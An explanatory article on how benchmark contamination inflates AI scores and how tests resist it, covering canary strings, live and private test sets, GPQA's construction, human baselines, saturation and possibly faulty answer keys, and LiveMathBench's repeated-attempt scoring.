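# Contamination-resistant mathematics and science benchmarks as measures of AI capability

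## Contamination and the ways a benchmark can resist it

An AI benchmark is a standard test made up of questions, an answer key and a scoring rule. Researchers give the same questions to many language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions in writing) and report the share each model answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and researchers use them to track how fast the field is advancing. Many of the best-known benchmarks test mathematics and science, partly because a computer can check a number or a multiple-choice letter without a human judge.

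A score measures ability only if the questions are new to the model. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other with earlier access to the answer key. Outsiders usually cannot tell which student a language model resembles, because many developers keep their training data private. Contamination occurs when test questions, their answers or close variants reach a model before or during the test, so that its score overstates its ability.

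Much recent work on benchmarks tries to prevent this, and a basic choice is whether to keep the questions or replace them. A static benchmark keeps the same questions after release, apart from corrections. A live benchmark regularly replaces its questions with newly published or newly written ones, to keep them newer than each model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer added nothing to the training data. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a general move from static to live tests, which it calls "dynamic", as training data grew to cover most of the public web.

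### How a model comes to see the questions

Developers pretrain models on text from across the web, so a benchmark's questions can end up in training data once they are published. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks soon appear in code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, which makes them hard to exclude from training data.

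Developers try to remove benchmark questions from training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes deleting every passage that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, plus the 200 characters around it. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Several benchmarks overlapped the training data almost completely, so OpenAI left them out of the paper. Training data can also contain test questions in translation. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models, gives an English training example that matches a test question in Urdu.

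Filters that select high-quality web pages can make contamination worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a suite of French and English models, mixed 35 benchmark documents into a large web corpus and ranked all the documents with four automatic quality classifiers. The classifiers that made training most efficient also ranked the benchmark documents higher. With one of them, keeping only the best 5% of pages raises the chance of training on a leaked question about twentyfold, because the filter discards most other pages but keeps the benchmark documents.

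After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on smaller collections of problems, which often come from the same exams and puzzle sets as the benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) checked for this overlap in Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the data for the last stage of fine-tuning. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage.

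Commercial developers have the same problem. Anthropic gives an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report that accompanies the model. A question from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model miscounted and arrived at 27903/32768, which would make the sum 60,671, but then wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic had already filtered the training data to remove exact copies of test questions, documents that closely resembled a test, and documents with a warning marker. Reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers remained.

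Scores can also rise without any test text entering the training data. A developer who trains several versions of a model, tests each on a public benchmark and releases the highest-scoring one has let the questions influence the choice. This is contamination only in a loose sense, because the information passes through the developer, but it has a similar effect on the score. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) uses that law as its framework for failures of AI evaluation generally.

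Finally, a model with web access may find a benchmark's answers while it is being tested. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used six medical benchmarks to test models that search the web over many steps. Some searches returned only a web address belonging to the benchmark, while others led the model to open a page with the question's wording, its source article, or the question and answer together. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, one model got 97.5% right when it had opened a page with the answer, against 84.4% when its searches had only returned benchmark addresses. Overall, contamination inflated scores modestly, by up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects. New questions are also open to this kind of leak once someone posts them online.

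Evaluators can reduce the effect of contamination. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company blocks sites that discuss Humanity's Last Exam, has another model read every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the tested model took it from such a site.

### How much contamination adds to a score

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of the questions correctly by its own ability, and has memorised the answers to a share *f*. The memorised questions contribute *f* to its score. Of the remaining 1 − *f*, it gets a share *p* right. Its expected score is

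*f* + *p*(1 − *f*) = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*).

A model with a true accuracy of 50% that has memorised 30% of the questions scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, or 65%. The extra 15 points come from questions it would otherwise have missed, since memorising a question it could already solve doesn't raise its score. Weaker models therefore gain more. With 30% memorised, a model with a true accuracy of 20% scores 44% and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 93%, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 49.

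The formula treats the memorised questions as a random sample of the test. In the example, the model's score would stay at 50% if it had memorised only questions it could already solve, and would reach 80% if it had memorised only questions it would otherwise have missed. GPT-3's developers had this problem when they compared scores on whole tests with scores on the clean part. A lower score on the clean part could mean that memorised answers had inflated the full score, or that the filter had flagged the easier questions.

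The formula also counts every memorised question as correct, but models often don't memorise the questions they have seen. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the difference by inventing 2,048 database and programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model that didn't know the fact could not reason its way to the answer and would score 25% by guessing. Singh trained two copies of each model on different halves of the facts, repeating every record 32 times. On tasks whose facts they had seen, the copies were right 28% to 36% of the time, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points. In the formula, that gives an *f* of 4% to 14%, even though all of those facts had been in the training data. Singh tested only two models, neither of them using step-by-step reasoning, and a larger model might well retain more.

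Another assumption, that exposure to some questions does not help a model answer the ones it has not seen, errs in the opposite direction. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions and then tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, scores rose by about 20% on both the seen and unseen halves, while scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. The model had apparently got better at one particular test. In such cases, counting only the memorised questions in the formula underestimates the inflation.

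A reader who knew *f* could recover the true accuracy, (score − *f*)/(1 − *f*), but outsiders almost never know *f*.

### How precise a score is

Even an uncontaminated score is uncertain, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have included. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the standard error of its score on *N* questions (the typical distance between the measured score and the true accuracy) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

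| True accuracy | Standard error, *N* = 100 | Standard error, *N* = 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 65% | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |

GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, has only 198 questions. A score falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 43% to 57% on it. A three-point lead therefore means very little. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

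Repeating the same questions reduces the standard error of a benchmark score less than adding the same number of new ones. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in a science benchmark, and it scored 52.6%. At that score, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points for 700 independent questions and 6.0 points for 70. Anthropic reported standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points across the models it tested. A given model solves two-thirds of these tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so repeated runs mostly give the same result.

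The standard error also helps estimate how much picking the best version of a model inflates its score. If ten versions all have a true accuracy of 50% and their scores on 100 questions vary independently by chance, the best will score around 58% on average, about 1.5 standard errors too high. The real inflation is smaller because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions.

None of this arithmetic detects contamination. Adding questions shrinks the standard error, but if the model has memorised 30% of the new ones too, the longer test gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated 65%.

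### Five defences

Benchmark builders have five main ways to keep the answers away from a model.

- **New questions written by experts.** GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions that specialists wrote for the purpose.
- **Recent questions.** LiveBench uses mathematics competitions from the past 12 months, among other sources, and adds new questions every few months.
- **Secret questions.** The owner keeps a private set, which it does not publish. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a pilot in which a Google model takes confidential tests inside a sealed computing environment. Google cannot read the questions, and the evaluators cannot read the model's internal parameters.
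- **Questions nobody has answered.** ForecastBench asks about future events, with new questions every day. The same idea covers open problems in mathematics, where no answer exists for a model to memorise.
- **Generated or altered questions.** GSM-Symbolic turns school word problems into templates and fills in the variables at random.

### Canary strings

Authors who do publish their questions can at least label them with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters placed in the benchmark's files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) credits the idea to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2018. The best-known example appears in every task of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. Later, anyone can ask the finished model for the string. It is too long and random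 to guess, so a model that recites it must have trained on a document that contained it.

Filtering works only if the developer cooperates, and Chen and colleagues point out that a developer who wants a higher score can ignore the canary string. Honest developers also disagree about the string's value. Anthropic filters on canary strings, but Google does not and relies on other methods, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that these methods let through benchmarks that Google did not think to list, as well as blog posts in which models work through test problems. A commenter who reported direct knowledge of Gemini, Google's model, replied that Google looks for the test questions themselves and so catches them with or without a string.

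The results do not settle the argument. According to the post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced the BIG-bench string, a list that includes models from both companies. An earlier post by the same author, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But blog posts about AI evaluation also contain the string, so a model could have learned it from one of those without seeing any test questions. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have trained on test questions, because people can copy or reword them without including it.

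### What still gets through

The five defences make contamination less likely but cannot guarantee that a score is free of it. Once an expert's new question is published online, it can enter training data like any other web page. Recent competition problems may resemble older ones, and a recent date protects a test only if the model's training ended before it. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 91.3% on 49 problems that the MathArena project had drawn from mathematics preprints of June 2026, the same month as the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic had not checked for overlap and wrote that it could not rule out some contamination.

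Keeping questions secret also has limits. Before the Google pilot, evaluators had to send their questions to the developer's model, so they relied on contracts and no-logging rules to keep the developer from recording or using them. Angulo and colleagues, who classify contamination by the defence it gets past, argue that a private test set blocks only one of their five types. A private genomics test, for instance, may be based on published case reports that were in the model's training data. Questions with no known answer resist contamination only until someone answers them. Developers can train on the public templates used to generate questions, and generated questions can be faulty. Human checkers found problems in about 10% of the samples in LatestEval, a reading test that a language model writes from recent news.

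Altered questions can also be used to check a test that has already leaked. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it found most of the question-and-answer text of CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in the training data. It rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Claude and two rival models all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, which is evidence against large gains from memorization. Anthropic also found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test with images from exams and textbooks, in the training data. Few of those questions could be altered without changing their difficulty, so the company left the benchmark out of its report.

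## GPQA: science questions written to defeat web search

In 2023 David Rein of New York University and seven colleagues paid specialists to write science questions that a web search could not answer. Their benchmark, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), is a fixed set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Many developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, when they release a model.

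Rein's team built GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. A typical experiment gives someone a hard question and advice from a more knowledgeable but unreliable helper, and counts how often that person reaches the right answer. The researcher needs a known answer to tell whether the supervision worked, but the person must be unable to find it without help, since otherwise the experiment wouldn't test supervision. Questions meet both conditions if specialists can answer them and clever outsiders can't, even with a search engine. The team judged GPQA hard enough for this work even with models well beyond the best public ones of 2023, and Belshaw's blog post *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research* takes its title from that claim. Researchers still use GPQA this way. *Collaborative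 Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, draws on it to study how a weaker judge can settle disputes between stronger models.

### How the team made the questions

Each question went through five steps.

1. A specialist, who held a PhD or was working towards one, wrote a question in their own field, with four options and an explanation of the right one.
2. Another specialist in the same field answered it and criticised it.
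3. The writer revised the question.
4. A further specialist answered the revised version.
5. Three outsiders with doctoral-level training in other fields tried it. They could use the web without restriction and earned large bonuses for correct answers.

"Google-proof" refers to the last step, in which skilled people with a strong reason to succeed tried to look up the answer or work it out from what they found, and most failed.

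Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests language models, includes a typical physics question. It gives the lifetimes of two unstable quantum states and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime. A solver who knows this needs only one division per state to see that a single option is far larger than both uncertainties. The question's wording offers few useful search terms to a solver who doesn't already realise that the uncertainty relation applies.

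Rein gave the costs in a blog post on NYU's site, *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*. GPQA cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary, which works out to around $270 for each of the 448 questions, or around $600 per Diamond question if the total is divided among those alone. The specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average. The rough budget for one question was two hours, with 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three outsiders, but the outsiders spent far longer than that. Recruiting was also hard, because most people with deep expertise have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

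### What the experts and the outsiders scored

The specialists who checked the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, and the outsiders 34%, according to the GPQA paper's summary, as quoted in the newsletter From the New World. Random guessing would score 25%. The outsiders spent an average of 37 minutes per question (median 30), according to *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025).

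Guessing raises all of these scores. If someone knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which is the previous section's formula for memorised answers with 25% as the accuracy on the other questions. A score of 65% corresponds to *k* = 53%, and a score of 34% to *k* = 12%. So the outsiders, with full web access and half an hour or more, could answer about one question in eight without guessing.

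Experts missed 35% of the questions in what Rein's team calls the extended set, which contains everything the writers submitted before any filtering. Some misses were the experts' own errors and others came from faulty questions, so the team read every expert response to separate them. In a quarter of the misses, the expert had explicitly admitted or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises expert agreement from 65% to 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35), and Rein treats the remaining 26% as the largest share of questions that could be faulty.

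### Diamond and its human baseline

The Diamond subset includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The outsiders also had to fail, which Vals AI defines as no more than one correct answer out of three.

Comparing a model with people on Diamond requires a human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same questions under stated conditions. The usual expert baseline, 65%, is wrong for Diamond because it comes from the unfiltered extended set. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independently measured scores, lists that figure and 34% for non-experts beside the 198 Diamond questions. On Diamond, experts scored 81.3% and non-experts 22.1%, according to *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*.

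| Group | Before filtering | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who checked the questions | 65% | 81.3% |
| Outsiders with web access | 34% | 22.1% |
| PhDs whom OpenAI recruited later | – | 69.7% (probable) |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The 81.3% is biased too, because the team used these experts' answers to choose the questions. If every validator had a 65% chance on every question, and the team kept only the questions that two validators both answered correctly, those two would score 100% on the remaining questions, while new validators from the same pool would still score 65%. Diamond's actual rule is looser, since it also admits questions that one expert missed through a slip. Every Diamond question therefore has at least one correct answer from its two experts, so the experts' score could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 81.3% means that about 37% of the questions, roughly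 74 of the 198, were each missed by one expert.

The filter had the opposite effect on the outsiders, lowering their score. Suppose each had a flat 34% chance on every question. All three would fail on 0.66³ = 29% of questions, and exactly one would succeed on 3 × 0.34 × 0.66² = 44%. The filter keeps both kinds, and the outsiders' average on them is about 20%. Their real Diamond score was 22.1%, so the filter alone could explain why people with a search engine did worse than guessing. The gap between experts and outsiders grew from 31 points before filtering to 59 on Diamond, and much of the increase comes from how the team picked the questions.

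A new panel avoids this problem because its answers played no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions and that o1 was the first model to beat them. o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it scored 77.3%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page, part of a UK government library of ready-made tests, gives 69.7% as the human expert score and credits the original GPQA paper. That conflicts with the paper's 81.3%, so the 69.7% probably comes from OpenAI's panel. It is about what a new panel should score, since removing faulty questions should lift experts above 65%, and without the selection effect they should fall short of 81.3%. However, OpenAI describes the panel only as experts with PhDs, so it is unclear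 how closely each person's field matched the questions or how long they had.

The date at which models overtook people depends on which of these baselines is used. o1 scored above 69.7% in September 2024 but below 81.3%. The earliest model above 81.3% on Vals AI's list is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Neither baseline is the score of a single person. The 81.3% combines chemists' answers to chemistry questions with physicists' answers to physics questions, while each model answers all 198.

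### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4, the strongest model that Rein's team tested, scored 39%. Corrected for guessing, its score was a *k* of 19%, a little better than that of the outsiders who used search engines. Vals AI later tested 138 models and model settings on Diamond using one procedure, so its list is the best single record of later results.

| Model | Released | Diamond score | Questions missed, of 198 |
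|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | 98.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 80.8% | 38 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | 31.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | 9 |

(The half questions arise because Vals AI asks everything in two formats, with and without worked examples.)

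The top GPQA score stopped rising after February 2026. By September 1, when Vals AI last updated its page, no later model on its list had beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the company had archived the test. It gave saturation as the reason, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Its top 15 models all scored between 92.7% and 95.5%, a spread of five or six questions. The research institute Epoch AI had reached the same conclusion in May. Its newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" after "remarkable staying power", and treats it as representative of tests that are text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by an expert in a few hours.

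Artificial Analysis still runs Diamond. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 96.3%. It scored 96.1% on another setting, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%. Each Diamond question is worth half a point, so the one-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is two questions. The standard error at a score of 95% is about 1.5 points, or three questions, so ranking these models by score is close to random.

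The way the test is run can affect a GPQA score far more than the choice of model. Inspect Evals measured GPT-5.1 at 65.2% in December 2025, while Vals AI reports 86.6%. The most likely explanation is reasoning time. In the Inspect Evals run, GPT-5.1 finished all 198 questions in about two minutes, whereas Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes over 197 of them and scored 92.9%. A reader who compared the 65.2% with the popular expert figure of 65% would misinterpret both numbers and wrongly conclude that GPT-5.1 was level with PhDs.

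### Flawed questions and the ceiling they set

Rein wrote the blog post after Twitter users found a mistake in one of GPQA's physics questions and began to doubt the whole benchmark. He answered that there are probably many more mistakes, but that they do less harm than people think. On this view, if 74% of the questions are sound, a model that improves from 40% to 60% is still getting better at science. Higher scores mean something different only above 74%, because further gains must then come from questions without a sound answer.

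The physics question that started the argument attached a set of Kraus operators to a quantum state, when only a quantum channel (a process that acts on states) can have one. The first expert answered it wrongly, put this down to carelessness and said they liked the question. The second expert pointed out the bad wording, but the single round of revision was already over, so the wording stayed. According to Rein, a formula also contained an error. Even so, a physicist who got in touch after the release could identify the intended option, because only that option met the general conditions that any such answer must satisfy.

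A model can score above the ceiling because some mistakes are predictable, and a solver who understands how question writers go wrong can work out what the writer must have meant. Rein describes progress beyond that point as the model getting better at predicting writers' mistakes, which is a real skill but a different one from answering science questions.

Rein put the ceiling for Diamond somewhere between 74% and 100%. The selection rule would suggest 100%, because at least one expert independently chose the keyed answer to every question, but an expert can choose that answer by luck or for a wrong reason. Rein guessed that this is rare and acknowledged in the post that nobody had measured it.

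Scores since then have more or less ruled out the lower end. If a share *e* of the answer key were wrong, and models answered those questions according to the actual science, no model could score above 1 − *e*. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% would then mean that at most about seven Diamond questions have a wrong key. This inference does not hold if models have learned to reproduce the errors, either by guessing what the question writer was thinking or by having seen the key.

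*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reaches a similar number by a different method. It uses a statistical model of each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, and ranks questions by how badly the pattern of answers fits the printed key. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions analysed (3.6%) as suspect, compared with 874 of 19,164 (4.6%) across all the benchmarks, so Diamond looks slightly cleaner than average. On the six suspect questions, weak models answered nearly at random while strong ones converged on the same wrong option. A wrong key would produce that pattern, but so would a very tempting wrong option, which GPQA's writers were trying to create. The audit leaves all the Diamond keys unchanged, on the grounds that only a specialist could tell which explanation is right.

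The best model, GPT-6 Astra, missed about seven of Diamond's 198 questions, and about seven would be suspect if the suspect rate held across the full set. If these are largely the same questions, Diamond can no longer measure improvement. A few specialists could check this by reviewing the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong.

### Whether the questions have leaked

Experts wrote new questions for GPQA in 2023, but the questions in a static benchmark don't stay new. The files are public on Hugging Face, a popular hosting site, where users must agree not to post examples online in plain text or as images, to reduce the risk that the examples end up in training data. Despite this agreement, Vals AI and Inspect Evals both print the question about the two quantum states, with all four options, on pages that any web crawler can copy.

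It is hard to check whether a particular model was trained on GPQA questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that even for most open models, developers disclose little more than the total number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. Their own model, Soofi S, which a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens, is an exception because the team lists the data source by source. For most other models, outsiders have only indirect evidence.

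In the best-known check on Diamond scores, Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score with the result of Epoch AI's own runs. The developer reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The figures were 74.9% and 73.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, and 71.5% and 71.7% for DeepSeek R1. The largest gaps were for Llama 4 Maverick, where Epoch AI's result was 2.8 points lower, and Mistral Large, where it was 2.7 points higher. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

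This comparison could have caught a developer reporting the most common answer among many attempts as if it were a single attempt. OpenAI's o1 announcement lists scores for both methods. Taking the majority answer out of 64 attempts raised GPT-4o from 50.6% to 56.1% but added less than a point for o1. Epoch AI found no sign of undisclosed majority voting, but its standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would miss a small exaggeration. The published score was higher in six of the eight cases, by less than two points in five of those six. That is roughly what we would expect if developers had a slight tendency to report their better runs, but also roughly what chance would produce.

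Epoch AI's comparison usefully showed that developers honestly report how their models score on the test, but it can't show whether the answers were in the training data. A model that has memorised part of the answer key will give the same memorised answers to Epoch AI and to its own developer, so the two scores will agree.

Altering the questions gives better evidence on memorisation. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites benchmark questions and produced 871 variants of the 198 Diamond questions. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. No model's score changed by more than 3.5 points, and nine models did better on the variants. As with Anthropic's rewritten CharXiv questions, the lack of a drop is evidence against large gains from memorisation, at least for these 2025 models.

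This evidence has two limits. First, language models checked the variants' answers, since no program can compute the answer to a question in organic chemistry. If the checkers and the tested models share a misconception, the wrong answer is marked correct, which could hide a drop in scores. For this reason, among others, *VeRA* keeps the Diamond results apart from its main tests of whether models rely on familiar questions. Second, rewriting a question catches a model that memorised the answer more easily than one that learned the method from a leaked explanation, because the second model can apply the method to the rewritten question as well.

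The rewritten questions show no sign of large-scale contamination in the sixteen models. But this test is weak, and the questions have been downloadable for three years, so at least one current model has probably seen some of them.

### Knowledge or reasoning

From the New World argues that GPQA measures highly specific expertise, though developers often present it as a test of reasoning. It points to how Rein's team built the benchmark as proof, since the team kept questions that specialists could answer and bright generalists could not. The generalists could presumably reason as well as the specialists, so they failed for lack of training in the field. On this view, language models acquire that expertise by reading enormous amounts of text, and a high score is no evidence of superhuman reasoning.

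The first half of that is right, but outsiders' failure shows only that knowledge is necessary. A question can also need a long derivation. An organic chemist commented on the newsletter's post that most chemists with a PhD would never have got the answer to one GPQA question without writing out all the possible forms of the molecules, and maybe not even then.

The test results support the chemist. Vals AI ran ten models on Diamond with and without extended "thinking", the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Thinking gives a model no new facts, yet nine of the ten scored 4 to 23 points higher with it. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 79.6% to 85.9% while writing about five times as much per question. The exception, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5 points lower with thinking, for no obvious reason. Writing at length may also help a model recall half-remembered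 facts, and these results don't rule that out.

*SuperGPQA* (2025), a much larger test in the same style, offers a cleaner comparison. It covers 285 graduate subjects, with about ten options per question. DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.4% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8%. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, which scored 32.1%. Both got most of their factual knowledge from that shared pretraining, so the 14-point gap between them is due more to how well they apply that knowledge than to how much they have.

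OpenAI's o1 announcement breaks the Diamond gains down by subject. It does not give the number of questions in each subject, but its majority-vote percentages match whole numbers of correct answers only if Diamond has 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions, 198 in total.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 points |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 points |
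| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 points |

The table covers too few biology questions to show that reasoning helps most in physics, which needs derivation, and little in biology, which needs facts. With 19 biology questions, a gain of 7.6 points is about one and a half questions. The gains in physics and chemistry are solid, at roughly 29 and 23 questions, and they are hard to explain if Diamond only tests specialist facts. They are also hard to explain by leaked answers alone, because the leak would have had to favour physics over chemistry, and o1 over a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier.

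## LiveMathBench: recent exam problems and repeated attempts

GPQA's questions have not changed since 2023, so they have had more time to enter the training data of each new model. LiveMathBench takes its questions from recent exams and competitions. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released the first edition in December 2024 and promised to keep adding new problems. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented the benchmark and a method for scoring how reliably a model solves a problem. They gave every problem to each model 48 times.

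### Where the problems came from

The December 2024 edition has 119 problems: 44 from mock papers for China's college entrance exam, 46 from the American Mathematics Competition (AMC, a contest for secondary-school students), 18 from the China National Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 from the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students. Each problem appears in English and in Chinese, making 238 items, and a model's score is the share of these items it gets right.

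A model that can't solve a problem in English usually can't solve it in Chinese either, so the translations add less information than the same number of new questions would. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error would be 2.6 points with 238 independent questions and 3.7 points with 119. The actual standard error is probably closer to 3.7.

Many of the original questions were multiple choice, and the team deleted the options. AMC questions have five options, so a model could get about one in five right by guessing. Options can also give away part of the solution. One AMC problem asks for the mirror image of the point (−1, ½) in the symmetry axis of the graph *y* = e^(*x*+1) + e^(−*x*) − 2. Replacing *x* with −1 − *x* swaps the two exponentials and leaves the graph unchanged, so the axis is the vertical line *x* = −½ and the answer is (0, ½). With options, anyone who realises that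 the axis is vertical can rule out every point whose second coordinate isn't ½ without finding the axis. The team also dropped mock exam questions with several right options and mock exam proof problems that relied on pictures.

Answers without multiple-choice letters are harder to mark because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as (2*n* + 2)/3 and 2(*n* + 1)/3. The team used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge and gave it the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer. They told it to accept equivalent forms, not to solve the problem again, and to mark anything doubtful as wrong. The team then compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's on 300 answers from each of five models, and the two agreed on 1,440 of the 1,500 (96%). This check treats GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and the paper reports no human marking.

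Liu and colleagues also made a hard split to separate the strongest models. It contains 21 English and 24 Chinese questions on which two reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-mini, had done poorly. Those two models score low on the split partly because its questions were chosen this way.

### Scoring many attempts at one question

A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators usually avoid this by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and giving each question a single attempt. Liu and colleagues report accuracy under greedy decoding as their standard score. OpenAI's reasoning models don't allow greedy decoding, so the team averaged their accuracy over 20 random attempts.

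An older measure, Pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. It comes from tests of programming, where a user can run several drafts and keep the one that works. Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a question and *c* of them are correct. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimate for that question is

Pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

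The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over questions.

In mathematics a user often can't tell which of sixteen different answers is the right one, so a single success among many failures is worth little. G-Pass@*k* (the G stands for "generalized") adds a threshold τ, the share of the *k* attempts that must be correct. If *m* is τ*k*, rounded up to a whole number, then for one question

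G-Pass@*k* at τ = Σ C(*c*, *j*) × C(*n* − *c*, *k* − *j*) / C(*n*, *k*), summed over *j* from *m* to *k*.

Each term is the chance that a random draw of *k* attempts contains exactly *j* correct ones. When τ is close to zero, one correct attempt is enough and the formula reduces to Pass@*k*. When τ is 1, every attempt must be correct and the formula becomes C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). This strictest case had already appeared as pass^k in τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents that use tools. The τ in the benchmark's name is unrelated to the τ in the formula.

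Take a question with 8 attempts, 6 of them correct, and let *k* = 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to draw four attempts:

| Correct attempts among the four | Number of draws |
|---|---|
| 4 | C(6, 4) = 15 |
| 3 | C(6, 3) × C(2, 1) = 40 |
| 2 | C(6, 2) × C(2, 2) = 15 |

Only two of the eight attempts were wrong, so every draw of four includes at least two correct ones. Pass@4 and G-Pass@4 at τ = 0.5 are therefore both 1. For the same eight attempts, G-Pass@4 falls to 55/70 = 0.79 at τ = 0.75, which requires at least three correct, and to 15/70 = 0.21 at τ = 1.0, which requires all four.

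To get a single number, the paper defines

mG-Pass@*k* = (2/*k*) Σ G-Pass@*k* at τ = *i*/*k*, summed over *i* from *k*/2 + 1 to *k* (for even *k*).

mG-Pass@*k* is the plain average of G-Pass@*k* over the thresholds above one half. In the example, only *i* = 3 and *i* = 4 count, so mG-Pass@4 is (0.79 + 0.21)/2 = 0.5.

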